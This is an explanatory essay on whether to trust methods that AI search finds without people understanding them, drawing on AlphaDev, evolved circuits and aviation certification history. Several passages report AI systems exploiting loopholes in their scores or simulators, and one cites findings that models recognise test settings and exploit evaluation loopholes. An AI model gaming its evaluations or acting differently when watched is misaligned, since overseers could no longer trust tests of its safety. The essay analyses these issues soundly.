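# Whether AI systems should be allowed to invent their own uses: open-ended exploration and human-directed design

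## What it means for an AI system to invent its own uses

Engineers normally use human-directed design, in which people choose the goal, the permitted means and the working principle before they build a machine. For some AI systems, people instead state what counts as success, and an automated process tries many methods and keeps the ones that score well. The result is a learned routine, a procedure that a system acquired through training or search and that no person wrote. Some learned routines outperform anything engineers had designed, and in some cases nobody can explain how they work. Researchers disagree about how much freedom to give such systems and when it is sensible to rely on what they produce.

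Sorting three numbers is a simple example of the difference. An engineer usually starts from a sorting network, which is a fixed list of comparisons. The network compares the first two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, then does the same with the first and third, then with the second and third. Given 9, 8, 7, this produces 8, 9, 7, then 7, 9, 8, then 7, 8, 9. According to *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024), each compare-and-swap takes four instructions on a common type of processor, so three take twelve. Six more instructions load the numbers from memory and store them back, for a total of 18, and the engineer can explain the purpose of each.

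*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that found a shorter sorting program without the researchers writing it. AlphaDev starts from an empty program and adds one instruction at a time. After each addition, a checker runs the program on test sequences, compares the output with the correctly sorted list, and returns a score that rises with correctness and falls with length. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs for any one sorting task. Its final program for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions.

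### How a search arrives at a method

In every process of this kind, a generator proposes candidate solutions, an evaluator (the test, score or judge that decides which ones to keep) rates them, the better ones shape the next batch, and the cycle repeats. The generator can be crude. According to Fortune (2026), older automated searches for good AI designs tend to vary designs at random or by a simple imitation of evolution, whereas a newer kind of AI agent reads research papers and forms hypotheses about which change to try.

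AlphaDev uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes actions more likely when they earn a numerical reward. A neural network uses the program so far and the current contents of the processor's memory to predict which instruction to add and how well the finished program will do. A search follows the promising sequences of instructions, and the outcomes become training data for the network. For comparison, the team built a version that altered programs at random and gave it at least as much computing time. It tried as many as 31 trillion programs, but failed to find the best ones when it started from scratch.

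A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training shifts the weights a little at a time to improve the score. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, describes training as a search through possible programs for one that does well against a stated objective. In an earlier essay that Willison also excerpts, Karpathy wrote that people supply the examples and a rough skeleton of the network, and training fills in the details. Training works best on tasks that can be restarted, attempted many times quickly and scored automatically.

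The cycle doesn't explain why a change works. The evaluator measures only results, so an odd step survives if it raises the score. AlphaDev produced its 17 instructions without an explanation, and the team had to work out afterwards where it had shortened the algorithm. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, wrote that one step "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". At that point, the engineers' network computes the smallest of three values, A, B and C. An earlier comparison has already guaranteed that B is no larger than C, so computing the smaller of A and B gives the same result with one fewer instruction.

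A list of 17 instructions is short enough to analyse in that way. A large trained network is much harder, because its routine is spread across millions or billions of weights. It therefore matters a lot whether people use the network itself or only something it helped to find. *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (Liu, 2026) describes a case of the second kind. Shellsort is an old sorting method that first compares items far apart in a list, then items closer together, and finally neighbours. Its speed depends on these distances, called gaps, and programmers have looked for good ones for more than sixty years. Liu trained a network of about 1.1 million weights to propose edits to small gap-generating programs, then scored each program by running it and counting operations. Five separate searches tried 40,647 distinct programs in total, and all five arrived at the same kind of rule, in which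 each gap is between 2.2 and 2.4 times the one before. The network is as opaque as any other, but people who sort with the result need only a list of whole numbers that begins 1, 3, 8, 20, 47.

People shape the outcome even when they leave the method open, because they decide what a candidate may contain. AlphaDev's team allowed a small subset of the processor's instructions and let a program read and write each memory location only once. They then reported an exhaustive search showing that no program shorter than 17 instructions exists. The next month Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program that looks up part of the answer in a stored table. Ullrich and Hack later used an ordinary notebook computer and no neural network to list every shortest program within an instruction set like AlphaDev's.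 Their minimum agrees with the original claim, so 17 is the minimum under AlphaDev's restrictions, though shorter programs exist without them.

The score was also imperfect, because for this task the evaluator rewarded short programs as a proxy for fast ones. Neri timed a plain hand-written program of 18 instructions against AlphaDev's 17-instruction program on several set-ups, and AlphaDev's took 6 to 29 per cent longer.

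### Four permissions

The question of whether AI systems should be allowed to invent their own uses combines four permissions, and a person can grant one while refusing another.

The most modest permission is to find the method for a goal that people have set. AlphaDev had little more than this. Liu granted an even narrower form, in which every candidate program had to produce a list of gaps ending in 1. Because the last pass is then an ordinary sort of neighbouring items, a bad candidate could make sorting slow but not incorrect.

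A system may also be allowed to use parts or tools for purposes nobody made them for. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) set two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The agents were scored on hiding and finding, and got no direct reward for touching objects. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were using the objects to protect themselves, and after another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the obstacles. Later, seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such surprises, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the box-riding to a quirk of the simulator, which let an agent push itself along even when it was not on the ground. The same freedom produced both the inventive play with ramps that the designers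 had hoped for and the box-riding they had not foreseen.

An AI system has more freedom when it can also choose its goal. In open-ended exploration, a search keeps producing new things without a fixed final goal. Dharna and colleagues describe a research agent called The AI Scientist that proposes its own ideas for machine-learning studies, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Nobody can check such a system against a target set in advance, but a person or evaluator still has to judge which of its products are worth keeping.

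The remaining permission lets people put the result into service before anyone can explain it. AlphaDev's team did not rely on this permission. They translated the sorting routines into the programming language C++, worked out what the new steps did, and sent the code for review before it entered libc++, a standard library that millions of developers use. A forecaster who uses GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, does rely on it. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, count GraphCast among the systems that often beat traditional simulations without any explicit representation of the physics.

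### Three kinds of understanding

"Nobody understands it" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

One problem is that nobody knows whether the method works. The remedy is verification, which means showing that a result meets its stated requirement, whether or not anyone can explain it. A sort must output the same items as its input, in ascending order. Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, and since the instructions only compare the numbers with one another, a program that sorts all six correctly will sort any three different numbers. Ties bring the count to the 13 patterns that Neri lists, and they need their own check because it is easy to write a program that passes the six and still turns 1, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 2. The number of orders grows quickly, from 24 for four numbers to 120 for five and 720 for six, and Ullrich and Hack found that checking every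 order during a search became impractical at about six numbers.

Tests cannot cover lists of every length, so a claim about all of them needs a proof. In tests on 25 tasks with between 10 million and 100 million items, Liu's gaps needed fewer operations on average than seven earlier sequences, though they beat the best of those by less than 0.1 per cent. Liu separately proved that, for every length N, the number of operations in the worst case grows no faster than about N to the power 1.024, apart from a slowly growing factor. The comparable limit for short, practical gap sequences had been N to the power 4/3 for decades. The proof adds some extra gaps, but they are all larger than 10 to the power 1,000, which is too large to matter on any real computer. When a proof is too long or intricate for readers to trust, mathematicians can check it with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that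 verifies every step of a formally written proof.

People may know that a method works and still not know when it will fail. The usual danger is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in testing and in use. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a player for the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The player learned to move in a way that kept the imitation monsters from ever firing. That trick depended on errors in the imitation and would have been worthless in the real game, but nobody could have learned this from the player's high test score.

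Knowing that a method works does not always mean knowing why. The AlphaDev team understood why its shortcut worked once they saw that an earlier comparison made part of a later one redundant, and they could then tell where else the shortcut would apply. A proof does not always provide such an explanation. Liu's theorem bounds the worst case but does not explain the small lead in average cost. For neural networks, interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes and how. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes tools that break a network's activity into features, which stand for concepts, and circuits, which combine features into algorithms. Researchers can understand some circuits but are still far from understanding a whole network.

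### Two positions and five questions

The case for giving AI systems wide freedom begins with what they can discover. Search can cover possibilities too numerous or too strange for people to work through, and Dharna and colleagues argue that even a careful fixed objective may shut out the unplanned intermediate steps that lead to the best discoveries. On this view, explanation is welcome but can come later, as it did for aircraft that flew before there was a theory of flight, and a working example gives researchers something definite to explain. Shalyt and colleagues raise, without adopting, the stronger possibility that some discoveries rest on mathematics an AI system cannot convey to people at all. Insisting on human understanding would then only slow progress.

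Opponents reply that a good score is weak evidence about anything the score leaves out. Designers omit constraints that seem too obvious to write down, and a search can then exploit the omission. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Shalyt and colleagues add that models which predict without explaining are harder to supervise and to prove wrong, and that their limits are harder to map. People who use the answers now and leave the explanation for later also build up what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt. Thomas McGrath of Goodfire would have people direct training itself, by using interpretability tools to predict what a piece of data will teach a model and intervening to change what the model learns.

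I doubt many people on either side would object to a three-number sort.

The dispute intensifies when tests cannot cover every input and a mistake would do serious damage. Five questions help classify a case: who set the goal, who limited the means, how people tested the result, who (if anyone) understands it, and how much damage a failure would do. The first two answers show what people permitted, and the next two show what they knew when they relied on the result.

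Two of AlphaDev's products differ in how completely they could be tested. One is a set of sorting routines, and the other is a faster way to decode numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending structured data. In both cases, people set the goal and limited the means, and the team could identify the step that saved time. The decoder ran roughly three times as fast as the human benchmark. But its evaluator checked 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses, and an encoded number can take vastly more forms than that. An error on a rare input could corrupt a message without anyone noticing. An error in the sorting routines would have wider effects, since the team estimates that programs call them trillions of times a day, but for three numbers the checker could try every possible order.

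## Aircraft that flew before aerodynamic theory

A well-known version of the comparison between AI and early aircraft comes from a 2017 argument between the machine-learning researchers Ali Rahimi and Yann LeCun. Rahimi, of Google, and Ben Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, had won an award at NIPS, a leading conference in the field, for an older paper that had lasted well. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported that Rahimi said in his acceptance speech, "Machine learning has become alchemy." He meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that they didn't understand well. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) noted that alchemists also made significant practical discoveries, so the word wasn't purely an insult.

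In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that in the history of technology "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before flight aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought the demand for theory had already done harm. For more than ten years, most researchers dropped neural networks in favour of methods with better proofs because training wasn't guaranteed to settle on a good solution, despite ample evidence that the networks worked. He compared this to looking under a street light for car keys lost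 somewhere else.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical methods "speed us up". He thought the problem was one of teaching rather than a lack of theory. Researchers talked about how whole models worked, which left newcomers mystified, and he wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that would let people pass on what they had learned. His later suggestions, quoted in MindBlog (2018), included ablation studies, in which researchers delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time to find out what each contributes. The same post quotes François Chollet, also of Google, as saying that many researchers had a favourite method for choosing a learning rate, the amount by which an algorithm corrects itself after each mistake, but no idea why it was better than the alternatives.

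Both men accepted that useful inventions can come before a theory of them, but they differed over how much understanding a field needs as it develops. The early history of flight may help answer that question.

### The Wright brothers' wrong number

Wilbur and Orville Wright had no theory of how a wing produces lift, but they had a formula for calculating it. Centennial of Flight's *The Wright Story* explains each term of the formula, which is usually written L = k S V² C. L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet, and V is the airspeed in miles per hour. C is a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and the Wrights took it from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The number k converts speed into pressure. It went back to John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century English engineer who studied windmills, and its accepted value was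 0.005.

The brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including a 150-pound pilot, when they flew it as a kite at an angle of 5 degrees in a 15-mile-per-hour wind. This calculation used 0.005 for k. According to NASA, the Wrights came to think that k was closer to 0.0033, and the modern value is 0.00326. Lift is proportional to k, so with k at 0.0033 the same wing in the same wind lifts 165 pounds, enough for the glider and a 65-pound pilot. It would need a wind of about 18.5 miles per hour to lift the full load.

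The glider did worse than that. According to NASA's *1901 bicycle tests*, its measured lift was a third of the prediction, which would be about 83 pounds at the design conditions. The wrong constant therefore accounts for roughly half of the missing lift, and the Wrights suspected that Lilienthal's tables were also wrong.

They checked the tables first with a wheel mounted on a moving bicycle, which proved too crude, and then with a wind tunnel. *Kitty Hawk in a Box* describes how they built the tunnel from an old grinder and scraps of wood, and the balances inside it from hacksaw blades and bits of wire. One balance turned until the forces on a small metal wing were even, and the angle gave the ratio of lift to drag. Because both forces act on the same wing in the same wind, k, S and V² cancel in the ratio, so an error in Smeaton's number could not affect the result. By mid-December 1901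 the brothers had found that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct and that Smeaton's number was badly wrong. Much of the remaining shortfall came from applying figures Lilienthal had measured on a long, narrow wing to a glider with short, broad wings.

The Wrights also used the tunnel to search for good wing shapes. They quickly tested more than 200 and studied the best 57 in detail, according to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*. This is a little like the automated searches in the previous section, with many candidates and one evaluator, except that the Wrights knew what each number in the score meant. When the glider disappointed them, they could split the prediction into factors and measure each one again. That's close to what Rahimi was asking for, and they did it without the theory that LeCun says came later.

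### Lift theory and the Davis wing

Mathematicians were starting to explain lift around the same time. Martin Kutta in Germany published a calculation in 1902, a year before the Wrights' first powered flight, and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia reached a general result in 1906. Air moves faster over the top of a lifting wing than underneath it, which mathematicians describe as a steady stream plus a circulation around the wing. The lift per foot of span equals the air's density times the stream's speed times the strength of the circulation. The equations for frictionless air allow any amount of circulation, so Kutta and Joukowski fixed the amount by requiring the air to leave the wing's sharp rear edge smoothly, as real air normally does.

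Ludwig Prandtl, in Göttingen, extended this to wings of limited length at the end of the First World War. Air spills around the tips and reduces the lift by an amount that depends on the aspect ratio A, the span divided by the average width. For a well-shaped wing at a small angle, the lift is proportional to 1/(1 + 2/A). That fraction is 0.75 when A is 6 and 0.6 when A is 3, so the wing with the lower ratio produces a fifth less lift for its area. The Wrights had run into this loss in 1901 and lengthened their wings the next year, long before the formula existed.

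An article in *Flying* on the sociologist David Bloor's book *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* describes how English and German scientists worked on lift between 1909 and 1930, largely cut off from manufacturers who built tens of thousands of airplanes without worrying about why wings worked. This fits LeCun's order of events well, at least for industrial practice.

Engineers could still be surprised after they had aerodynamic theory. Walter Vincenti, an engineer and historian, made one example famous in the book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. By the 1930s, American designers usually chose a wing's cross-section from a catalogue of shapes that the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, had measured in wind tunnels. David R. Davis, an inventor working alone, brought the Consolidated Aircraft company a shape that resembled nothing in the catalogue. Trained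 engineers could find no scientific basis for Davis's claims, according to War on the Rocks, but in September 1937 Consolidated agreed to pay for a test on a small model. The results were so good that people suspected a fluke or a calibration error. The company used the wing anyway on the B-24 bomber, and American factories built more than 18,000 of the planes.

The explanation came a few years later and used another of Prandtl's ideas. In 1904 he had shown that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface, called the boundary layer. This layer causes less drag when it flows smoothly than when it is turbulent, and Davis's wing shape delayed the turbulence. According to Euroavia Forlì-Bologna, a student aviation association, drag in the wind tunnel was about 10 per cent below average. But smooth flow also needs a smooth surface, and production wings were much rougher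 than the model. The association says their gain was negligible.

If that is right, the Davis wing is an early case of distribution shift. The tunnel result was accurate for the polished model, but nobody at Consolidated could have known that it depended on the polish, because nobody knew why the drag was low. The makers of the P-51 Mustang fighter chose a smooth-flow wing on purpose, and they filled and painted its surface to keep the flow smooth.

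The mistake also did little harm. Consolidated's engineers could measure the wing's lift and calculate its strength by ordinary methods, so only its drag was unexplained. The bomber still flew when the advantage failed to appear, but it burned more fuel than they had expected from the tunnel test.

### The Comet and the limits of testing

A mismatch between testing and use can do much more harm. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January and April 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, and all 56 people aboard died. The cause was metal fatigue, which engineers had studied since the nineteenth century. A pressurised cabin stretches slightly and relaxes on every flight, and enough repetitions can crack metal that would survive the same load once.

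De Havilland had tested for this by putting a section of cabin through repeated cycles of pressure. The section lasted more than 16,000 cycles, yet the two aircraft broke up after 1,290 flights and about 900. Government investigators then placed a whole Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the skin split, after the equivalent of 3,057 flights. The earlier test was misleading because the engineers had already used the same section to prove that the cabin could hold twice its normal pressure. That overload permanently stretched the metal at its most heavily stressed points, which made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in the aircraft that carried passengers.

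The Comet was human-directed design throughout. Its designers understood the principle it worked on and tested for the right danger, but this didn't prevent the accidents. Understanding the aircraft did help afterwards, because investigators could recover the wreckage, trace the cracks to the corners of openings in the cabin skin, and tell the designers what to strengthen.

Even perfectly realistic trials without a failure can only put an upper limit on a system's failure rate. Suppose the system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate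 could still be as high as 3 per cent, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3 per cent.

Rules for large airliners usually require that a failure that could destroy the aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years, and a hundred would need about 3,400. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Changing the system to fix the fault requires still more testing, because the earlier hours were flown on a different system.

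Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, analyzed the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* using an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

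They also examined a common shortcut, in which testers track how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and project the trend forward. For one experimental program, the chance of an error on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. A flight program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so to meet the target it must fail on fewer than three inputs in a million billion. On the projected trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

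Systems that act rarely take less time to test. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can try each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 1.32 years. The calculation doesn't apply when people can list every input, as they can for AlphaDev's three-number sort.

Hardware engineers get around the limit by building from parts that fail independently. Suppose an aircraft needs only one of its three power supplies, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing all three in that hour is one in a billion. About 3,000 hours of testing each supply without a failure can then replace 3 billion hours of testing the whole system. This works only if the failures are unrelated, which engineers have to show from knowledge of how the parts work and what could make them fail together.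 Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify this assumption for software at such low failure rates, because programs written separately may still share mistakes. Three copies of one learned routine would be worse, since they would all make the same error on the same input.

Theory reduces the need for testing in other ways. The lift formula let the Wrights measure C on a piece of sheet steel and predict the lift of a full-sized wing at another speed. But a theory can be wrong, so engineers have to test it too. Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* describes measurements on 19 related wings, made to check calculations from a then-new theory of supersonic flight.

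### Learned components in the cockpit

Aviation regulators now have to decide what to accept in place of this kind of knowledge when part of an aircraft is a trained network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the usual evidence doesn't work for networks. For ordinary flight software, engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the lines of code that meet it, and run tests until they have exercised all of the code. A network's weights don't correspond to requirements in any way a person can read. Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise doesn't help either, because every input passes through all of its neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100 per cent.

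The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance. An applicant documents the training data and the training process, tests the finished network on separate data, and gives a numerical limit on how much its performance could drop on new inputs. EASA also wants explanations for the engineers who certify the system and the pilots who use it. Where full insight into a model's logic isn't possible, the agency accepts a partial account but expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

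What a regulator will accept depends mainly on what a failure would do. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level, from A for failures that could destroy the aircraft down to D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at level A or B, and only networks that finish training on labelled examples before installation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) likewise separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and plans to begin with the fixed kind. An early American case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces a slower conventional calculation, is rated level D, and can be ignored by the pilot. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the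 network met the existing rules, and the FAA made no concession for its being only one part of a larger program.

The regulators' reasons are limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods, but the boundary between levels B and C is also close to where testing alone becomes impractical. For large aircraft, level C usually applies to failures that must happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this by testing takes 300,000 hours without a failure under the 3/n rule, or about four months with a hundred units running continuously. Level B usually applies to failures that must happen less than once in 10 million hours, and the same hundred units would need 34 years to show that.

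The rules for AI in aviation are still unfinished. EASA published its first formal proposal on AI in November 2025, and comments closed the following March. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that by September 2026 the agency had not yet published its responses or a second proposal for particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. Developers have objectives to meet, but Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods are acceptable.

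In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on its outputs without such a check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. This European principle could allow people to use some results before anyone can explain them. An opaque program that proposes a bracket for engineers to analyse and load-test could be acceptable, while an equally opaque program that warns pilots about terrain would need much more evidence.

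General-purpose AI is further from meeting such a standard. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet numerical reliability thresholds. They conclude that computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour or complete its tasks correctly every time. This is partly because developers often can't trace how an input led to an output, and because tests before release don't reliably predict behaviour afterwards. In one study they cite, training language models to sound warm raised their rate of errors, such as unsafe medical advice, by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

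The contrast with aviation is real, though weaker for software than for hardware. Nobody has measured a one-in-a-billion failure rate for conventional flight software either, and Butler and Finelli argue that nobody could. Certifiers accept that software because people can read it and trace it to its requirements. People can't read a learned routine in this way, so certifiers have only the tests to rely on.

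### Objections to the comparison

Critics of the analogy can point out that early engineers already had physics to build on. The Wrights could calculate the load on a strut with Newton's mechanics, and they knew that lift grows with the area of the wing and the square of the speed. Researchers have no comparable formula for predicting from a trained network's weights how it will respond to an unfamiliar input.

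A defender can reply that the science available to the Wrights was poor where they needed it. The accepted value of k was about 50 per cent too high, and experiments corrected it. Doctors have also long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody knew. Machine learning does have some regularities. For example, a language model's average error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers add data and computing power.

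I think the critics have the stronger argument here. Smeaton's number was wrong by the same proportion for every wing and speed, so correcting it fixed every prediction that used it. But a curve of average error doesn't help a certifier predict how a network will handle a rare input, and correcting the network's answer to one input may leave it wrong on the next.

Another objection is that an AI model, unlike a wing, may adapt to its test. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that models have exploited loopholes in evaluations. This undermines the 3/n argument, which assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions of use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, clean trials limit its failure rate only in tests, however many are run.

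This objection applies only to some systems. The Collins network turns flight data into a suggested altitude and receives no information that would reveal a certifier's presence. The objection is serious for AI agents that can read their surroundings and may behave in ways their developers did not intend. Keeping the weights fixed, as the FAA plans to do at first, would prevent a model from drifting after approval, but the model could still give one answer in a situation that resembles a test and another answer elsewhere.

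Simpler systems can fit their tests too closely without recognising that they are being tested, as the Doom player did when it exploited errors in a simulation of the game. The Wrights took a mild version of the same risk when they chose among 200 wing shapes by their performance in a wind tunnel. They dealt with it by flying a new glider in 1902.

The analogy also leaves out who was at risk from mistakes. Lilienthal died in 1896 after a glider crash, and for years the people who flew poorly understood machines were mostly risking themselves. By contrast, a small number of AI models now serve applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it. *Google AI Expert* reports a related point from Rahimi, that alchemy may be good enough for a photo-sharing service but AI had become too important to society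 to develop that way. LeCun was defending researchers' freedom to work on methods they couldn't yet explain. The Wrights' gliders are evidence for his position, but each flight put only one volunteer at risk.

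## Circuits and chips that work in ways engineers cannot follow

The Davis wing lost its advantage because its low drag depended on a polished surface, and nobody at Consolidated knew this. Automated search can produce electronic circuits that depend on much stranger conditions. In the best-known example, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex let a computer program rewire a real chip, partly at random, and keep the versions that came closest to doing a simple job.

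### A chip that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose wiring a computer can change by loading a new string of bits. Thompson used 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, in one corner of its square grid. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, apply a simple logical operation such as AND or OR, and send out the result. A string of 1,800 bits configured these cells, with 18 bits for each. No string could damage the chip, so the program could try any of them.

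The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally add a clock and count its ticks during one cycle of the tone. Thompson provided no clock and no external timing parts. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so a signal that ran through all 100 cells in turn would arrive within 500 nanoseconds. One cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

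The program was a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and recorded the average output voltage. The score was the difference between the two tones' averages. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program bred the other 49 from parents selected by rank, so that the top string had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. Each new string had a 0.7 probability of combining the start of one parent with the end of another. The program then flipped bits at random, an average of 2.7 per new string.

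Thompson had to design the score carefully. In earlier attempts the test checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1, and the search failed because small improvements did not raise the score. When the score used the averaged voltage instead, progress was slow but steady. The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best one roughly copied its input, and after 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. At five seconds per circuit, the run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

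To find out which cells mattered, Thompson locked cells to constant values and kept each lock that did no harm. Only 32 cells could not be locked without making the circuit worse. Some of these had no connection through which their signals could reach the circuit's output. Locking one of them severely reduced performance, although no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

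A digital designer would never have produced this circuit, because it breaks the rules that make digital design possible. The voltages in logic gates vary continuously and take time to settle. Designers can treat them as ones and zeros only if each gate settles before its inputs change, so they normally let signals feed back into earlier gates only when a clock ticks. Thompson's circuit had many feedback paths and no clock. Designing it on paper would have required solving linked equations for every piece of metal and silicon in that corner of the chip. Engineers avoid such calculations by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts can affect one another. The genetic algorithm needed neither the equations nor the restrictions, because it tried each circuit on the real chip and measured the output.

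The same freedom made the circuit depend on the conditions of the experiment. During the run the chip's temperature stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the fast tone began to drop out briefly. Opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening lowered the chip's temperature to 23.5°C and caused similar errors with the slow tone. Temperature changes the resistance, capacitance and delays inside a chip, which were the circuit's only means of measuring time.

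When Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. It also did worse on another chip of the same model. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, measured how much such chips can differ. They loaded one hand-designed oscillator, which like Thompson's circuit had no clock, onto four modern chips of a single model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles a second, a spread of about 6 per cent. In an ordinary digital circuit, the clock allows enough spare time between steps to absorb differences of this size.

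Researchers who later probed Thompson's circuit explained much of it, including the odd cells, which lie on or next to signal paths whose delays are critical. They could not explain how it measures time. Whenever the input goes high, all the logic settles within about 20 nanoseconds and then seems to stay still. But within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping, the output is correct for the length of time the input was high. Some physical property of the chip must preserve that information, perhaps a slow change of charge in an unintended capacitance. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect.

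Their partial explanation still let the researchers assess one kind of failure. A circuit with feedback can work normally for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, and a five-second test would almost never catch this. Such a failure is very unlikely here because every high half of the input wave returns the logic to the same settled state.

### An oscillator search that produced a radio

Thompson's tone circuit did what he wanted, but *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that sometimes met its target in a way nobody had intended. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal by itself. Designers normally set the frequency with capacitors, which take up a lot of room on a chip, so Layzell left them out. The search could use ten transistors on a board of programmable switches.

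Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell had to give some credit for any strong output, even noise. Circuits scored higher as their frequency approached 25 kHz and as 20 readings taken over two milliseconds became more consistent. Frequency counted toward the score only above 60 Hz, because a circuit might otherwise have earned credit for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

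Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough during the brief test to pass for an oscillator's output. Layzell had excluded one outside signal but hadn't thought of the others.

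This was a failure for anyone who needed an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell were more interested in it as a discovery. They argued that a simulated search could not have produced a new kind of sensor this way, because a simulation contains only the effects its author puts in. The search had no built-in information about radio waves or about a printed track's ability to receive them, yet the resulting circuit used its parts for a purpose nobody had made them for.

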